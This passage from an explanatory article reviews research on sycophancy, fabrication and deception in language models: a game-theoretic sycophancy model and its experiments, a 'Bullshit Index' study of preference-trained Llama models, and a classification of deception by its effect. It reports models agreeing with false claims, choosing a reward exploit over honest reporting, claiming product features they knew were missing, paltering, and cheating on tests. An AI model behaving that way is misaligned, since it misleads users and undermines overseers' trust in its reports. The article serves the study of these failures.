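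Always agreeing and always correcting are both Berk–Nash equilibria in this example. The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced the term for behaviour that seems best to the agent, given the evidence the behaviour produces and the limited set of beliefs the agent can hold. Some rewards produce no such equilibrium. If agreement earns approval 30% of the time and honesty 40%, an agent that always does one concludes that the other is better, so it can alternate between them indefinitely.

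| Chance of approval | Agent with correct beliefs | Agent in Xu and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty above 50%, agreement below | Honest | Honest |
| Agreement above 50%, honesty below | Agrees | Agrees |
| Both above 50% | Chooses whichever earns more approval | Can settle on either |
| Both below 50% | Chooses whichever earns more approval | Alternates |

The model predicts that, to rule out sycophancy, developers would have to make honesty succeed more than half the time and agreement less than half the time, so rewarding honesty more than agreement would not be enough.

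This prediction applies only when a response that agrees and one that corrects can both do well or both do badly, as with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When raters choose directly between the two, the responses' chances of winning add up to 100%, so the agent's simplified beliefs are exactly right and the two agents no longer differ.

### The experiments on six model families

Xu and colleagues tested six models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, in a 50-round game. In each round, a simulated user made a false claim, such as that the Earth is flat, and the model chose AGREE or CORRECT. It then received a score of 0 or 1, drawn at random, with a fixed probability of scoring 1 for each choice. The prompt included the last ten rounds and an instruction to maximise the user's satisfaction score. The team repeated the game ten times for each of 100 pairs of probabilities.

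The results broadly matched the theory. Models rarely agreed when honesty was the only response that usually scored, and nearly always agreed when agreement was the only one that did. The agreement rate varied widely when both usually scored. Models switched between honesty and agreement most often when both usually failed.

An agent without the faulty belief would show much the same patterns if it simply repeated a choice that had just scored and switched after one that had failed. It would switch in 20% of rounds when both choices score 80% of the time, and in 80% of rounds when both score 20% of the time. An agent that estimates each choice's chance of scoring separately can also get stuck on the worse choice if it never tries the other one.

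A more direct test would be to give a model a history in which both choices had always been approved, then ask it to estimate the chance of approval for each. Estimates close to 100% for both would mean that the model can represent this, contrary to the theory.

The game also provides little evidence about ordinary sycophancy. The models were told to maximise a score, so they were following instructions when they chose AGREE because it scored well. Their weights did not change during the game, so the experiment tested how models use recent examples in a prompt rather than how preference training shapes models.

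In a second experiment, on deception, models could either earn 10 points for an honest report or attempt an exploit that earned 100 points if it succeeded and lost 100 if it failed. The exploit has the higher expected score only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. When the system prompt told models that the risk was under 10% and that they rarely changed this belief, they chose the exploit almost every time, even when it always failed. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a belief that evidence cannot correct, but the prompt had told the models to keep that belief.

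### Whether a shared equation means a shared mechanism

Xu and colleagues extend the theory to fabrication by replacing agreement with a fluent false answer and honest correction with a truthful answer. The equations stay the same, and the agent now mistakes fluency for accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two failures are formally the same problem, in which a system pursues an observable stand-in for quality. Their account resembles the proxy compression hypothesis, but attributes the failures to the model's beliefs as well as to the grader.

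A shared equation is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The same exponential formula describes the cooling of a cup of coffee and the decay of a radioactive sample, but insulation slows only the cooling. The theory does not link the value of θ for agreement to its value for fluency. A model could learn that agreement is not rewarded and still act as if fluent fabrication is. The theory is therefore compatible with two independent failures, and it does not predict that reducing one would reduce the other.

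The substitution also hides a difference between the failures. A sycophantic model may know the correct answer and withhold it, but a model that has never learned the chemist's birthday cannot choose to state it, so its only honest option is to decline to answer. Neither experiment tested fabrication. The theory also explains fabrication as a result of feedback, so it does not cover base models, which guess at obscure facts without having received any.

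### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) apply Frankfurt's definition to language models. They count sycophancy as one form of bullshit, along with unverified claims (which include hallucinations), empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words" and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. They do not list reward hacking as a form, but they blame training that rewards user satisfaction for making all this behaviour more common.

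Their Bullshit Index compares a model's claims with what it seems to believe:

index = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here p is the probability the model gives to a statement when asked about it in a multiple-choice question, y is 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims it is false, and r is the correlation between p and y. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the index is about 0.01. If it does the reverse, the index is the same, because a consistent liar's claims also depend on its beliefs. If it asserts the first and last and denies the others, its claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs and the index is 1.

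The index separates fabrication that reflects a mistaken belief, which scores low, from fabrication that disregards the model's beliefs, which scores high. However, p comes from the model's answer to another question, so it is closer to a knowledge check than to a direct measurement of internal belief.

### How preference training changed the claims

To test the effect of preference training, Liang and colleagues used 3,600 shopping scenarios in which a user wanted a product with a particular feature. They varied whether the assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it lacked the feature, or no information either way. They then compared Llama models before and after preference training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

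| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues found that the models' beliefs changed much less than their claims, and concluded that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. More than 80% of responses now received the top satisfaction rating.

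These results are strong evidence that one reward can increase both fabrication, where the assistant claims a feature without any information about it, and misreporting, where it claims a feature it knows is missing. Both fit the narrow definition of reward hacking, since approval rose while the answers became less accurate. The experiment had no comparison group trained to give accurate answers, but general damage to the model would not easily explain why its errors shifted so heavily towards what users wanted to hear.

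The results also count against uncertainty collapse as a complete explanation. False claims rose somewhat more when the assistant lacked information, as that theory would suggest, but they still rose by 56 percentage points when it had the correct information.

"Indifference" may overstate what happened. After training, the assistant was still 30 points more likely to claim a feature that was present than one that was absent. A model's Bullshit Index can also rise just because the model answers yes more often. Suppose a model assigns ten statements probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If it asserts every statement above 0.5, its index is 0.13. If the threshold drops to 0.1, the index rises to 0.48, although the model's claims still depend entirely on its beliefs. The increase that Liang and colleagues measured could therefore reflect a bias towards good news as well as a loss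 of concern for truth.

The same caution applies to sycophancy. In Yang and colleagues' logic puzzles, models adopted the user's wrong answer ten times as often when they could not solve the puzzle as when they could. Models that ignored the truth altogether would have adopted it equally often in both cases.

Liang and colleagues also found large increases in paltering, which is misleading language that contains no false statement, so checking facts alone would miss it. In the shopping scenarios, paltering rose by 57.8%, about as much as unverified claims. Before training, the two reduced the quality of people's purchases by similar amounts. After training, the effect of paltering nearly doubled, while that of unverified claims barely changed.

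Across a more varied set of 2,400 scenarios, the four forms of misleading language rose by only 8–10%. These figures are less certain because a model, o3-mini, labelled the responses, and people doing the same task agreed little more often than chance would predict. The preference-training comparison also used only small Llama models.

### Deception defined by its effect

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups failures by their effect on the recipient. It defines deception as output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs in the people or systems that receive it. The definition does not require the model to have beliefs or intentions.

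Their example is a model that tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have seen the negative evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or the false belief may serve an objective the model has, such as keeping the user engaged. The sentence is the same in all three cases, and all three count as deception.

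Shi and colleagues place these cases on a scale from behavioural to strategic deception. Behavioural deception is a side effect of training. They call deception strategic only if there is evidence that the model has an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to achieve it, and chooses its output for that reason. They put hallucination at the behavioural end, along with most current sycophancy and specification gaming, but accept that the last two could become strategic in models that better understand their situation.

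This is a classification more than a causal theory, so it makes few predictions about how the failures arise. Its main prediction is that better training signals should reduce behavioural deception, while strategic deception also calls for limits on a model's objectives and on the information it has about its situation. Researchers can test which kind they face by varying whether misleading someone would benefit the model. Højmark and colleagues did something similar by changing what o3 believed about its graders.

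The classification also shows gaps in testing. Shi and colleagues reviewed 50 benchmarks and report that all of them test for false content, although their table lists one, AbstentionBench, only under omission. 18% of the benchmarks test whether a model leaves out important information, and three touch on true but misleading statements. *Behavioral and Strategic Deception in Large Language Models*, which uses nearly the same classification, found no benchmark among 35 that targeted such statements. Researchers therefore know little about the kind of misleading language that became most harmful in the shopping experiment.

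An obvious objection is that the definition stretches the word "deception". A stopped clock gives people false beliefs, but we wouldn't say it deceives them. Deceiving someone ordinarily implies an intention to mislead, so applying the word to a wrong birthday suggests a motive for which there is no evidence. It could also make real evidence of strategic deception harder to recognise, because almost all the cases counted as "deception" might be ordinary errors. Shi and colleagues reply that their definition is practical, because users suffer the same harm whatever the cause and researchers can identify misleading output without first settling whether models have intentions. That is a good reason to study the cases together, but "misleading output" would describe them just as well without implying a motive.

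The definition also covers some cases of each failure but not others. An invented answer that happens to be right gives the user a true belief. Sycophantic comfort may create no false belief. A game-playing agent that steers its boat in circles to collect power-ups is hacking its reward without communicating with anyone, and a coding agent that cheats on a test and openly discloses the cheating misleads nobody.
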